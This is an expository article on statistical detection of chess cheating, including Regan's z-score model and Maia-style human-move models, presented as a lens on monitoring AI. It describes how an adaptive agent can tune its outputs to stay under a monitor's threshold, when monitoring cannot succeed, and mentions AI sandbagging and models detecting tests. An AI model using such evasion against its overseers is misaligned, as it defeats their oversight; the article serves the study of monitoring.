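# Detecting a Capable Agent That Adapts Its Outputs to Avoid Statistical Scrutiny: Chess Cheating and AI Monitoring

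## The problem, and the chess terms it needs

Cheating detection in chess means judging from a player's moves whether a computer chose some of them. Computers have played better than the best humans for about twenty years, so a hidden phone gives a player a large advantage. Tournament organisers, playing websites and FIDE (the International Chess Federation, the game's world governing body) therefore run statistical tests on game records. Players know about these tests, and a cheater can adapt by taking help on only two or three moves, or by passing over the computer's best move for one that looks more human. The record will then look much like an honest player's.

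AI developers face a version of the same problem, because a model that can tell when they are testing it may be able to adjust its answers accordingly. In both settings, a monitor, which can be a person or a program, judges an agent from a record of its outputs, and the agent can choose those outputs with the monitor in mind.

### An agent that picks its own distribution

Suppose that an honest agent produces each possible output, in each situation, with some probability. Call the whole set of these probabilities its output distribution, P. The agent under scrutiny is free to choose a different distribution, Q. The monitor sees n outputs and must decide whether they came from P. Departing from P brings the agent some gain G(Q), such as won games, and a flag from the monitor costs it some amount c, so it looks for the Q that maximises

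$$G(Q) - c \cdot \Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{flag}).$$

To illustrate the statistical terms, let P be a fair coin and suppose the agent profits from heads. In 100 flips, a fair coin gives 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, and about seven honest runs in ten land between 45 and 55. The fair coin is the null model, which is the model of honest behaviour with which the monitor compares its observations. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the observed total and the expected one, so 65 heads is z = 3. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who built the best-known statistical test for chess cheating, uses the same coin to explain that test to tournament arbiters. He writes in *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (2025) that a score of 65 occurs naturally about once in 750 runs. A monitor that flags every total of 65 or more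 will therefore flag an honest agent as dishonest, which is a false positive, in about one honest run in 750.

Power is the probability that the test flags an agent that is in fact dishonest. Against a coin weighted to fall heads 60% of the time, the 65-head line has a power of only about 18% over 100 flips. Over 400 flips, with the line still at z = 3, power rises to about 86%. A smaller bias needs a much longer record. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

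$$D(Q\|P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

which gives the average evidence per output, in bits, that the outputs came from Q and not from P. For the 60% coin it is 0.029 bits a flip, and for a 55% coin 0.007. Halving the bias halves the agent's gain and cuts the evidence to a quarter, so the monitor needs four times as many flips to reach the same confidence. That exchange rate favours a patient cheat.

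Now suppose the agent can turn the coin over by hand whenever it likes and knows that the test's threshold is 65 heads. It keeps a running count and makes sure that the total ends at 64. That is more heads than the 60% coin gets on average, but the test's power against this agent is zero. The 18% power was calculated for one particular Q, and this agent has chosen a different one.

Ordinary anomaly detection does not account for a source that adapts to the detector. In its simplest form, as the survey *Anomaly Detection* describes it, the analyst defines a region of normal behaviour and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. That works for a worn bearing, whose vibration does not depend on where an engineer sets the alarm threshold. The survey lists adversaries who adapt to look normal as one reason this simple approach runs into trouble. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and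 colleagues, 2004) points out that nearly all data-mining methods assume the source of the data is independent of what the analyst does. In its example, spam filters worked well at first, but spammers learned to insert innocent words and found a new trick after each repair. Methods that allow for gradual drift in the data do not solve this, because they let the source change over time but not in response to the filter.

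Dalvi and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each alteration the spammer makes to a message. The spammer looks for the set of alterations with the smallest total penalty that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if getting through is worth more than that penalty. For example, a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. Similarly, a chess cheat can disguise the help by playing worse moves, but enough worse moves will remove the advantage the help gave.

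Game theorists began to study inspection problems in the 1960s, for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how a statistical test becomes a game once the inspected party can manipulate the data. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) studies the version closest to the P, Q and n above. The defender must decide whether a sequence came from P while keeping false positives below a fixed limit, and looks only at how often each output occurs. The attacker starts with a sequence from some other distribution and may alter it up to a set amount of distortion. Barni and Tondi showed that there is an "indistinguishability region", a set of starting distributions for which the chance of missing the attacker does not shrink to zero however long the sequence grows. In that region more data will not be enough, and the monitor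 needs a different kind of test or evidence. They also proved that the attacker does better when both sides know P only from a sample of honest outputs than when both know it exactly. In chess, a sample is all that anyone has, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind a human player's moves.

### Engines, ratings and matches

A chess engine is a program that analyses a position and ranks the possible moves. It scores positions in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Centipawn loss is how much worse a played move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move leaves a player at +0.50 and the played move leaves them at +0.20, the loss is 30 centipawns. An engine match is a played move that is also the engine's first choice.

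Playing strength has its own number, the Elo rating. From the ratings of two players, R_A and R_B, the system computes the score A should expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 0.50, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. The FIDE Ethics Commission, in its reasons for two cheating convictions of 2017, put the best engines at 3000 to 3400 and the best human at about 2830. The strongest engine of late 2026, Stockfish, has an estimated rating near 3650. By the formula, a 2830 player would score about one point in a hundred games against it. (Ratings are strictly comparable only within one pool of players, and engines mostly play other engines, so this is a rough figure.)

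Match rates vary much less than ratings do. The expected rate of matching Stockfish's moves rises only from 39% for an ordinary club player rated 1400 to 61% for the world elite, rated 2800. A player rated about 2100 matches on about 50 moves in 100, which is why Regan can use the coin. Some matches are moves that anybody would find, and if a fifth of all positions have such an obvious best move, the expected rate on the rest runs from almost 25% to slightly over 50%. A 2100 player who copied the engine on all 100 moves would stand out clearly, at z = 10. But one who matched at the world elite's rate for 100 moves would reach only z = 2.2, and about one honest player in seventy does that well by luck.

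How to read such a score depends on where the game took place. Over-the-board games are played on a physical board with arbiters in the room, while online games are played on a website, usually with the player alone at home. The two settings have very different base rates, meaning the share of monitored players who are dishonest, estimated before seeing evidence about any individual. Regan puts the base rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 over the board, and between 1 and 2% online. Among 10,000 players in either setting, a test that catches every cheat and wrongly flags one honest player in a thousand would flag about ten honest players. It would also flag one or two cheats over the board, and 100 to 200 online.

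### The accusation of 2006

The world championship match in Elista, Russia, in autumn 2006 shows what goes wrong when someone simply counts how often a player's moves match a computer's. Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov held rival world titles, and Kramnik won the first two games. On 28 September Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, complained in an open letter that Kramnik was visiting his private toilet suspiciously often. The match's appeals committee thought Danailov's count was exaggerated but still found the visits unusually frequent, and it closed the players' private toilets. Kramnik forfeited the fifth game the next day. Play resumed on 2 October, according to the FIDE Ethics Commission's chronology, which is printed in full in ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission rules on Short and Topalov/Danailov* (2007).

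On 4 October, fifteen minutes before the seventh game, Danailov issued a press release comparing Kramnik's moves, after the memorised opening phase of each game, with the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. These are his figures, as ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006) reproduced them:

| Game | Moves counted | Matches with Fritz 9 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 41 | 63% |
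| 2 | 46 | 40 | 87% |
| 3 | 46 | 40 | 86% |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 78% |

Danailov gave the total as 78%, which is the plain average of the five percentages. His counts add up to 165 of 215, or 76.7%. The row for the third game must also be wrong, because that game had only 28 moves after the opening phase. Regan, who began studying chess cheating because of this press release, believes Danailov meant 24 of 28. That would make the total 149 of 197, or 75.6%.

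If each of those 197 moves is treated as a coin flip with a 61% chance of a match, the rate for a player rated 2800 (Kramnik's rating was 2743), the expected total is 120 and the standard deviation is just under 7. That makes z 4.2, a result that luck alone would produce about once in 75,000 tries. The 61% is for a modern engine, not Fritz 9, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests why the figures impressed people.

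The null model is wrong to give every move the same chance of a match. Many chess positions leave only one sensible move, such as recapturing a queen or stepping out of check to the only safe square. A strong player and the engine will both find it, so the match is almost no evidence of cheating. Regan re-ran the games and published the logs in *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* (2006). In the second game, 25 of Kramnik's 46 moves were basically forced. If those count as certain matches and the other 21 moves each have a 51% chance of matching, the expected total rises from 28 to about 36, and Danailov's 40 matches drop from z = 3.6 to z = 1.9. The game stands out only because it had the highest match rate of the five games.

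Jason Buczyna, who was helping with the analysis, found an even more striking match with a second engine, Rybka, which agreed with 30 of Kramnik's last 32 moves in the second game, 16 of them in a row. In the emails of Buczyna and Regan (2006), Regan went through the moves one at a time and judged all but 11 to be more or less forced. Of the 11, five were ties, where Rybka scored several moves as equally good, and two were inferior moves by Kramnik that did not match. For the rest, Regan guessed how often a strong grandmaster would find the engine's choice, giving about 70% for a move that Rybka rated 0.29 of a pawn above the alternatives and about 85% for one with a margin of 0.40. Kramnik's opponent, Topalov, matched Rybka on 78% of his own moves over the same stretch. Regan could not reproduce Danailov's figure for the third game, in which Topalov matched Fritz more often than Kramnik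 did.

Regan preliminarily concluded that there was "no determinative statistical evidence of cheating", and added that this did not prove there had been none. He later developed his model from the guesses in those emails, which gave a probability for each move in each position.

FIDE's Ethics Commission ruled in July 2007. Coincidence statistics could be a reason for suspicion but nothing more, it held, and publishing them in a press release amounted to an accusation without evidence. It reprimanded Danailov for the release, by three votes to two. Topalov received a severe reprimand, mainly for a newspaper interview in December 2006 in which he said outright that Kramnik had cheated; the commission called his responsibility for the press release "quite a minor one". Ten years later the FIDE Ethics Commission was still using the case to explain why move-matching on its own does not prove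 cheating, though its account runs two things together. It sets the 78%, which covers five games, beside "the relevant 32 moves", which appear to be the closing moves of the second game from the Rybka test. (In 2026 FIDE suspended Kramnik himself for repeated public accusations of cheating against other grandmasters, as World Chess reported.)

### Why chess is a useful test bed

Few other fields offer as much material as chess on agents who try to beat a statistical monitor. Players leave a complete public record of their decisions across hundreds of thousands of games, and an engine can score each decision. Engines also play far better than the people who cheat with them. In *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play*, Regan told the Los Angeles Times that ordinary code on a smartphone can beat any human alive. Even a little help should therefore make a difference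 that a monitor has some hope of detecting.

There are also many cheats. Chess.com, the biggest playing site, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). The same paper describes cheats who limit their assisted moves because they know that detectors look for many excellent moves. In the simulations of *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), a player who consulted an engine on only a handful of moves per game was very hard to catch with tests of move quality. The main difference from AI is that a chess cheat borrows strength from outside, and the monitor can compare the resulting play with that of thousands of honest players of the same rating. An AI model's strength is its own, the deception to fear may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), and there may be no honest population to compare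 it with.

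## How Kenneth Regan's model turns moves into a z-score

Regan's model replaces the guesses in his 2006 emails with a formula, and it is the only statistical method that FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve. In *littlewoods law* (2013), Regan described it as a model of playing skill that detects cheating as a by-product. It uses a player's rating to calculate the probability of every legal move in each position the player faced. It then adds up the probabilities of the engine's first choices to get the number of times an honest player would be expected to match the engine, and compares that with the actual number.

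### Valuing the moves and discarding positions

The model usually analyzes one player's games from one tournament, perhaps 150 or 200 usable moves. An engine first evaluates the positions. An engine playing a game mostly analyzes the move it ranks first, so Regan runs it in a slower mode that fully evaluates up to 50 moves per position, which in most positions covers every move worth considering. Regan and Haworth reported in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) that this took six to eight hours per game on one processor core with Rybka 3, the engine used for the first version of the model.

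Regan then discards the positions that would mislead the test. According to the FIDE Ethics Commission, he leaves out

- the first eight moves of every game, and any later moves before the first "novelty", meaning a move that no player rated 2300 or above had played before
- sequences in which the players repeat the same position
- positions in which one side is ahead by more than three pawns
- everything from move 71 on.

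A player may have memorized an opening move, so matching the engine there shows only preparation. Including repeated positions would count the same decision several times. A player who is winning easily has little reason to look for the best move.

In more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that players made larger errors when one side was ahead, even by the smallest margin. They therefore also adjust the engine's values, measuring the gap between two moves on a logarithmic scale, ln(1 + x), where x is the size of the advantage in pawns. Falling from 0.00 to −1.00 counts as ln 2 = 0.69, while slipping from +2.00 to +1.00 counts as only ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41.

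### A probability for every legal move

Rank the legal moves from best to worst, and let δ_i be the adjusted gap between the best move and the i-th best. The model gives the i-th move the probability

$$p_i = p_1^{\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)},$$

where p_1 is the probability of the engine's first choice, and s and c describe the player's skill. For the first choice itself δ_1 = 0, so the exponent is exp(0) = 1. Worse moves have larger exponents, and because p_1 is less than 1, a larger exponent means a smaller probability. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1, and only one value of p_1 makes them do so.

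The sensitivity, which Regan calls s, sets the scale on which a player notices differences between moves. A player with a lower s is better at noticing small advantages. A higher consistency, c, mostly makes large errors less likely. Regan's *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024) links low s with Anatoly Karpov, a world champion known for his strategy, and high c with Mikhail Tal, another world champion, who thrived in complicated positions.

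Take a position with three legal moves, where δ is 0, 0.2 and 1.0, and a player with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5. For the second move, δ/s is 2, its square root is 1.41, and exp(1.41) is about 4.1. For the third, δ/s is 10, its square root is 3.16, and exp(3.16) is about 23.6. That leaves one equation to solve:

$$p_1 + p_1^{4.1} + p_1^{23.6} = 1.$$

The solution is p_1 ≈ 0.728, and the other two probabilities are about 0.271 and 0.0006. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), Regan compares choosing a move to rolling a 1,000-sided die. In this position, 728 faces would show the best move, 271 the second-best and one the third-best.

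Those values of s and c are close to the ones that Regan and Haworth found for players rated 2400. With their values for stronger and weaker players, the same position comes out like this:

| Rating | s | c | Best move | 0.2 worse | 1.0 worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 75% | 25% | 0.002% |
| about 2400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 73% | 27% | 0.06% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 67% | 30% | 2.8% |

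The chance of matching the engine hardly changes over 1,100 rating points, while the chance of the bad mistake changes more than a thousandfold. This helps explain why match rates vary so much less than ratings do. Strong players differ from weak ones mostly in making fewer large errors, and a large error lowers the match rate no more than any other miss.

The formula also accounts for the forced moves that distorted Danailov's count in 2006. If the best move is 2.0 better than its only alternative, the 2400 player finds it 96% of the time. When five moves are nearly equal and the rest are much worse, the player chooses each of the five about 20% of the time.

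Regan fits s and c for each rating to real games. The current training set contains all the available over-the-board games at slow time limits from 2010 to 2019 in which both players were rated within 10 points of a marker. The markers are spaced every 25 points from 1025 to 2825. He selects more widely below 1500 and above 2500, where there are fewer games. He chooses the parameters so that the expected number of matches and the expected average error equal the actual figures in the training games. The parameters don't account for an accused player's own style, so someone rated 2200 gets the parameters of other people rated about 2200.

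Economists would normally model choices of this kind with a simpler formula, p_i = p_1 · exp(−(δ_i/s)^c), in which each probability is a multiple of p_1 rather than a power of it. Daniel McFadden shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for work on such models. Regan found that in chess the simpler formula grossly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, whereas his own underestimates it only slightly. However, his model is less stable, and in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2023) he warned that it has "perilous dynamics" and needs careful tuning.

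Newer versions also use how a move's value changes as the engine searches deeper. A move that falls into a trap may get the highest value when the engine searches only a few moves ahead, and it probably looks best to a human too, until a deeper search reveals the flaw. With these shallower values, the model can rate an inferior move as more likely to be played than the best one, which it does in about 15% of positions. As a result, it predicts the move played two to three percentage points more often.

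### Expected and actual matches

For each turn t that remains in the sample, let r_t be the probability of the engine's first choice (the p_1 of that position), and let m_t be 1 if the player chose that move and 0 otherwise. Then

$$z = \frac{\sum m_t - \sum r_t}{\sqrt{\sum r_t(1 - r_t)}}.$$

The numerator is the actual number of matches minus the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total, if the turns are independent. A turn with a 50% chance of a match adds 0.25 to the variance under the root sign, while one with a 96% chance adds only 0.04.

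Suppose a player made 250 decisions in a tournament, that the r_t add up to 130, and that the variance is 55. The standard deviation is then √55 = 7.4. If the player matched the engine 156 times,

$$z = \frac{156 - 130}{7.4} \approx 3.5,$$

a score that an honest player would reach about once in 4,300 tries. (The FIDE Ethics Commission misprinted one step of this in its reasons of 2018. For positions with two equally likely moves, it gave the standard deviation as the square root of half the number of positions, when it is half the square root. Its version would make it 11 matches for 250 such positions, not 8.)

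Successive moves are not independent, because a player who finds a good plan may play several good moves in carrying it out. Regan and Haworth acknowledged this but assumed independence so that they could add and multiply probabilities across turns. Regan now corrects for the dependence afterwards by drawing millions of random samples from the training games, measuring how much their totals vary, and raising the standard deviation to match. The size of the increase depends on the rating. If the correction were 10%, the z of 3.5 would fall to 3.2, which an honest player would reach about once in 1,400 tries. He considers a single correction factor good enough because the dependence is mostly between neighbouring moves. The dependence does not carry over from game to game, since the shared opening moves are no longer in the sample.

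### Three tests for three ways of playing well

In 8 to 10% of positions, two or more moves tie for best, and counting only first choices gives a player no credit for picking one of them if the engine lists another first. Regan therefore runs three tests on the same moves. The *move-matching* test counts only first choices. The *equal-top-value* test counts any move that ties for best. The *average scaled difference* is the mean of the adjusted gaps δ between the best move and the move played, and here a low figure is suspicious.

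The probabilities also give the expected value of that average. In the three-move position above, the 2400 player's expected loss is 0.271 × 0.2 + 0.0006 × 1.0, or about 0.055, and the 1600 player's is 0.089. The tests overlap a good deal, but an evasion that works against one may not work against another. A cheat who always chose a move 0.03 below the best would never match the engine, but the average difference would be only 0.03, about half of what Regan and Haworth measured for players rated 2700. FIDE combines the three results into a single z-score and applies its official thresholds to that score. All three tests use totals or averages, so the order of the good moves doesn't affect the results.

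### Screening first, then the full test

The full test takes hours of computing per game, too long to run on every player in a large tournament. Regan's system therefore starts with a quick screening, which counts engine matches, calculates average centipawn loss, and compares both with what is usual for the player's rating. With quick access to a server, the results can be ready within an hour of the games finishing. The screening reports them as a Raw Outlier Index, which uses the same scale as the 100 coin flips, so 50 is normal for the player's rating and 5 points are one standard deviation. A score of 65 is an amber alert, 70 is orange, and 75 is red.

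An arbiter can use the index to decide whom to watch or to check a complaint. Regan told arbiters in 2025 that people who check a suspect's games at home tend to find too many matches. An engine's first choice often changes as it calculates, and an accuser may count a match if the player's move was the first choice at any point. Accusers also tend to pick the most suspicious stretch of a game. The screening always runs the engine in the same way and by default counts every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

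But the screening uses broad averages and ignores how hard the positions were. In the sample of 250 decisions above, suppose that 130 matches was only the average for the player's rating, and that the positions were unusually forcing. If the full test puts the expected number at 145, the same 156 matches give z = 1.5 instead of 3.5. Regan says such a drop is the most common outcome when a screening result leads to a full test, and that scores above 65 often fall into the normal range. Only the full test is suitable for judging a player. In 2023 the screening gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored four points out of nine, a weaker result than one would expect from someone using an engine.

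### Turning the moves back into a rating

A z-score means little to most chess players, so Regan also reports an Intrinsic Performance Rating. He calculates it in reverse, by finding the values of s and c that best fit the player's moves and looking up which Elo rating has those values. One advantage, which Regan raised in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), is that moves provide a larger sample than game results. A professional might play only 50 games in a year but make well over a thousand decisions.

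Even so, the margins of error are wide. Karpov and Tal tied for first place at Montreal in 1979, with 12 points from 18 games each. Karpov's intrinsic rating for the event was 2625 ± 155 and Tal's was 2730 ± 185, against official ratings of 2705 and 2615. The two ranges overlap too much to show which of them played better.

The rating also depends on which moves go into it. Regan looked at the 2024 Candidates tournaments, whose winners qualify to challenge for the world titles. Overall, the players performed close to their average rating of 2627. They performed at well over 3000 on moves they made within five seconds, but at only about 2200 on moves that took them at least ten minutes. Presumably people move fast when the move is easy and think for a long time when they are in difficulty, and the model does not fully account for how hard a position is. Regan lists better measurement of difficulty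 among his next tasks. Until then, an intrinsic rating above 3000 for a hand-picked set of moves could just mean that those moves were easy.

The verdict depends on the z-score, which comes directly from the expected totals and not from the intrinsic rating. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an economics consultancy's account of the model, wrongly describes the final step as a comparison between the intrinsic rating and the player's official one. In *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, the chess writer Howard Goldowsky reports Regan telling him that the intrinsic rating "does not have forensic standing". That rating comes from fitting a curve to one player's moves, whereas the parameters behind the z-score come from thousands of games.

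### Testing the test on honest players

If the model is right, honest players' z-scores should follow the bell curve, with only about one in 32,000 above 4. Scores that high are so rare that the far end of the curve is hard to check on real players. Regan instead runs millions of trials on "Frankenstein Players", composites that he assembles at random from real games. He adjusts the standard deviations until the composites' scores follow the upper part of the bell curve at every rating level.

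These trials are good evidence that the model does not flag too many honest players whose ratings are accurate. They provide little evidence about the test's power, because composites of honest games contain no cheating and so cannot show how many cheats the model would miss, however many trials are run. Regan drew this distinction in a 2024 talk, answering "Yes" to whether the model was safe and "Can improve?" to whether it was sensitive.

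Before relying on the model in 2017, the FIDE Ethics Commission also sought an outside opinion from Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney with no previous formal role in FIDE. Watkins supported the approach and found nothing very controversial in how the model worked, but said a z-score should not be used as a decisive test of guilt.

### When the rating is out of date

The model compares players with others of the same rating, so it misjudges anyone whose rating is inaccurate. This mostly affects children and teenagers, who can improve faster than their ratings rise. The pandemic made the problem much worse, because official ratings stood still while young players kept improving at home.

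Regan handled this with a rule of thumb. In autumn 2020 he looked at how young players were performing five to seven months after the freeze and estimated that teenagers gain about 15 rating points a month. For children under 12 he first used 30 points a month and later 25. He gives less credit for gains above a rating of 2000. In May 2024 he was still using much the same formula, which often changed the ratings of more than half the entrants in large open tournaments.

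Expected match rates rise from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800, or about 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points. A teenager whose playing strength has risen by 180 points in a year, while their official rating stayed the same, would match the engine's choice about seven more times than expected in 250 decisions. With a standard deviation of 7.4 matches, that would add almost 1 to the teenager's z-score even though they hadn't cheated.

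Longer records make the problem worse, because the error from a wrong rating grows in proportion to the number of moves, while random variation grows only with its square root. Suppose a player's true strength is 100 points above the official rating. Over 250 decisions, this adds about 0.5 to z. Over 10,000 decisions, or about 300 games, it adds about 157 matches against a standard deviation of 47, so an honest player would average z = 3.3. Regan names this as a limit of his method and says that he validated it on samples of 4, 9 and 16 games. The composites may also hide the problem, because errors in different players' ratings tend to cancel out when their games are mixed, while a real player's rating is off by the same amount in every game. A monitor who wants to catch a cautious cheat by collecting more games will therefore also need a more accurate rating.

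Regan says he can detect and correct such errors with cross-checks, as long as not everyone is cheating. In the 2017 cases, he also gave the accused the benefit of the doubt by testing them against a higher rating than their official one.

### Engines disagree, and honest games can look perfect

There is no single correct list of best moves, because engines rank moves differently and the same engine's ranking may change as it searches deeper. For the same nine games by a player whom FIDE later convicted, the combined z-score was 3.00 with Stockfish 7 and 4.69 with Komodo 10.2. An honest player would reach the lower score about once in 740 tries and the higher one about once in 730,000.

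The choice of engine matters less when two moves are close, because the model gives them similar probabilities. If an engine rates one move just 0.01 above another, the model gives the 2400 player in the example a 55% chance of playing the first and a 45% chance of playing the second. Another engine might reverse the order, which could turn a match into a miss, but over many such positions these changes should largely even out. Regan also repeats the test with several engines. In 2017 the official result came from Rybka 3, with Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish as checks. He looks for closeness to strong engines in general, without trying to identify the one a suspect used. Repeating the test makes the conclusion more robust when the results from all the engines support it, as they did in that case, but it doesn't show which of two very different z-scores is right.

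*On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess* (2015), by the University of Kent computer scientists Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, is the best-known criticism of engine analysis. They looked for suspicious play in 120,000 games from before 2005, nearly all played when no engine could have helped a strong player. Of these, 70,000 dated from before about 1950. They first analysed every game with Stockfish 3 at a shallow depth of 8 plies (a ply is one move by one player). According to *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's summary of the paper, they then searched the more suspicious games again at greater depths, until 250 were left for a search to 22 plies.

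Some of these games were close to perfect. Max Weiss, playing in New York in 1889, made 26 perfect moves in a row after the opening. If each of those moves had a 55% chance of a match, the z-score would be 4.6, even though Weiss could not have had help from an engine. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that it is generally unsafe to treat the moves of a single game as evidence of cheating. They also showed that the usual measures of similarity have no definitive values, because the results vary with search depth, and even between identical runs if the engine runs on several processor threads.

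This may count less against Regan's model, because the paper used two simpler measures, defined in the University of Kent's *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*. The Coincidence Value is the share of a player's moves, after the opening, that the engine rates as highly as its own first choice. The Average Error is the mean loss in centipawns. Neither accounts for how likely a human of a given strength was to find each move. At least two of Weiss's 26 moves were plain recaptures, for which Regan's formula would give a high probability of a match. Regan and Haworth also ran each engine on a single thread, which avoids the variation between identical runs.

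Oxera blurs this difference by reporting that Regan's system would have flagged at least 92 players in the Kent study, which did not use his measures. Even if the figure did apply to Regan's model, it would not be alarming. With two players in each of 120,000 games, 92 cases are about one in 2,600, which is how often an honest player's z-score exceeds about 3.4 by luck.

The warning about single games still holds. Goldowsky reports that Regan prefers at least 200 positions but can work with as few as 20, and a short game may not provide even that many. In 2009 the grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov accused Igor Kurnosov of cheating in a game they had just played, and FIDE sanctioned Mamedyarov for the accusation. By the Kent measures, Kurnosov had played only six perfect moves in a very short game, too few to count even as a false positive, so the moves could not have revealed cheating even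 if he had cheated.

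## Learned models of human play as the standard of comparison

Regan's formula represents a position only as a list of engine values. If the gaps between the moves' values are the same in two positions, the formula gives a player the same move probabilities in both, even if the best move is a routine recapture in one and an odd-looking retreat in the other. Adding values from shallower searches partly corrects this. A neural network can instead learn from the board which moves people tend to play. Given a position and a rating, it produces a probability for every legal move, so it can replace the formula and its two skill parameters as the null model.

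### Predicting the human move

The best-known network of this kind is Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They started from Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. They kept its network design but trained it on games from Lichess, a free playing site with a public archive, to predict the move that the human had actually played. Maia consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, with 12 million training games apiece. (These are Lichess ratings, which are not comparable with FIDE's.)

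The test used 10,000 new games per band, excluding each side's first five moves and any move made with under 30 seconds left. Each network was most accurate for players in or near its own band, with a peak accuracy of 50.8% for the lowest-rated network and 52.9% for the highest. Stockfish predicted between 33 and 41% of the human moves, and Leela at most 46%. Weakening an engine did not make it play more like a human, and even versions of Stockfish that could search only a few plies ahead matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

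*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one, trained on 169 million games, that adjusts to the player's rating. The newest version is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. It was trained on Lichess blitz games (about three to eight minutes per player) from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels count equally. Its input includes both players' ratings and the seven previous positions. On a test set of 884,049 positions, it predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The previous record was 55.9%, held by Allie, the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie also predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign.

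Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, compared Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same positions:

| Lichess rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| above 2800 | 48.5% | 58.0% |

Monroe and colleagues think that accuracy for weaker players is levelling off at around 50% because those players are inconsistent, and no model can predict a choice that the same person would make differently tomorrow. This limit matters little for a null model, which needs accurate probabilities more than correct guesses. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy does not capture the natural variability of human decisions.

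Perplexity is a better measure for this purpose because it can show improvement that accuracy mostly misses. It is 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the moves people played. When Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested Maia and Maia-2 in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, the two models had almost the same accuracy, 51.3% and 51.5%. But perplexity fell from 5.45 for Maia to 4.53 for Maia-2, so the typical probability of the move played rose from 0.18 to 0.22.

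### The likelihood ratio

Let P be the human model and Q a model of how someone with engine help would play. The likelihood ratio of a move m is

$$\mathrm{LR}(m) = \frac{Q(m)}{P(m)},$$

and by Bayes' rule, the odds that the player is cheating after the move are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose the human model gives a move a probability of 0.02 and the engine model gives it 0.6. The ratio is 30, so the move multiplies the odds that the player used an engine by 30. For an obvious recapture, the two probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.99, and a ratio of 1.02 barely changes the odds. A natural-looking move that the engine rates poorly might have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, which divides the odds by 30.

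The probability of cheating after a move with a likelihood ratio of 30 depends on the base rate. Online, with 1% of players cheating, the move raises the probability from 1% to 23%. Over the board, with 1 cheat in 10,000 players, it raises the probability from 0.01% to only 0.3%. A second move with the same ratio would raise these probabilities to 90% and 8%.

Those figures hold only if the two moves are the whole record. Everyone plays some unlikely moves, and a monitor has to multiply the ratios for all the moves, including the many that are below 1. The Conversation gives an example from Go. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, its model of human play estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. If a person had played it, that would have been evidence of computer help, but any human could have made the move.

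Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a ratio of 30 becomes 4.9 bits on the same scale as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The multiplication is valid even when successive moves depend on each other, as long as each probability takes the earlier moves into account. Maia-3 partly does this by including the recent positions, whereas Regan has to correct for dependence afterwards.

The method is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the human probability of the first move is really 0.06, the ratio is 10, not 30. The same threefold error on each of five moves would overstate the odds by a factor of 243. Accuracy figures don't measure such errors, because they depend only on the move each model rates most likely.

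The ratio also depends on the kind of cheating Q describes. If someone consults the engine on one move in ten, at random, and otherwise plays like P, the probability of the suspicious move is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078, and the ratio falls from 30 to 3.9. The move the engine rejects now has a ratio of 0.9, so it counts much less in the player's favour.

### The strongest players are the hardest case

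Maia-3's training data include few games at the highest ratings. All games with an average rating above 2600 share one category, which carries no more weight than a single 100-point band lower down. When Carlson raised the players' ratings to 3200 for one middlegame position, the model's probability for the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27. He found nothing in the training data that could justify such a drop.

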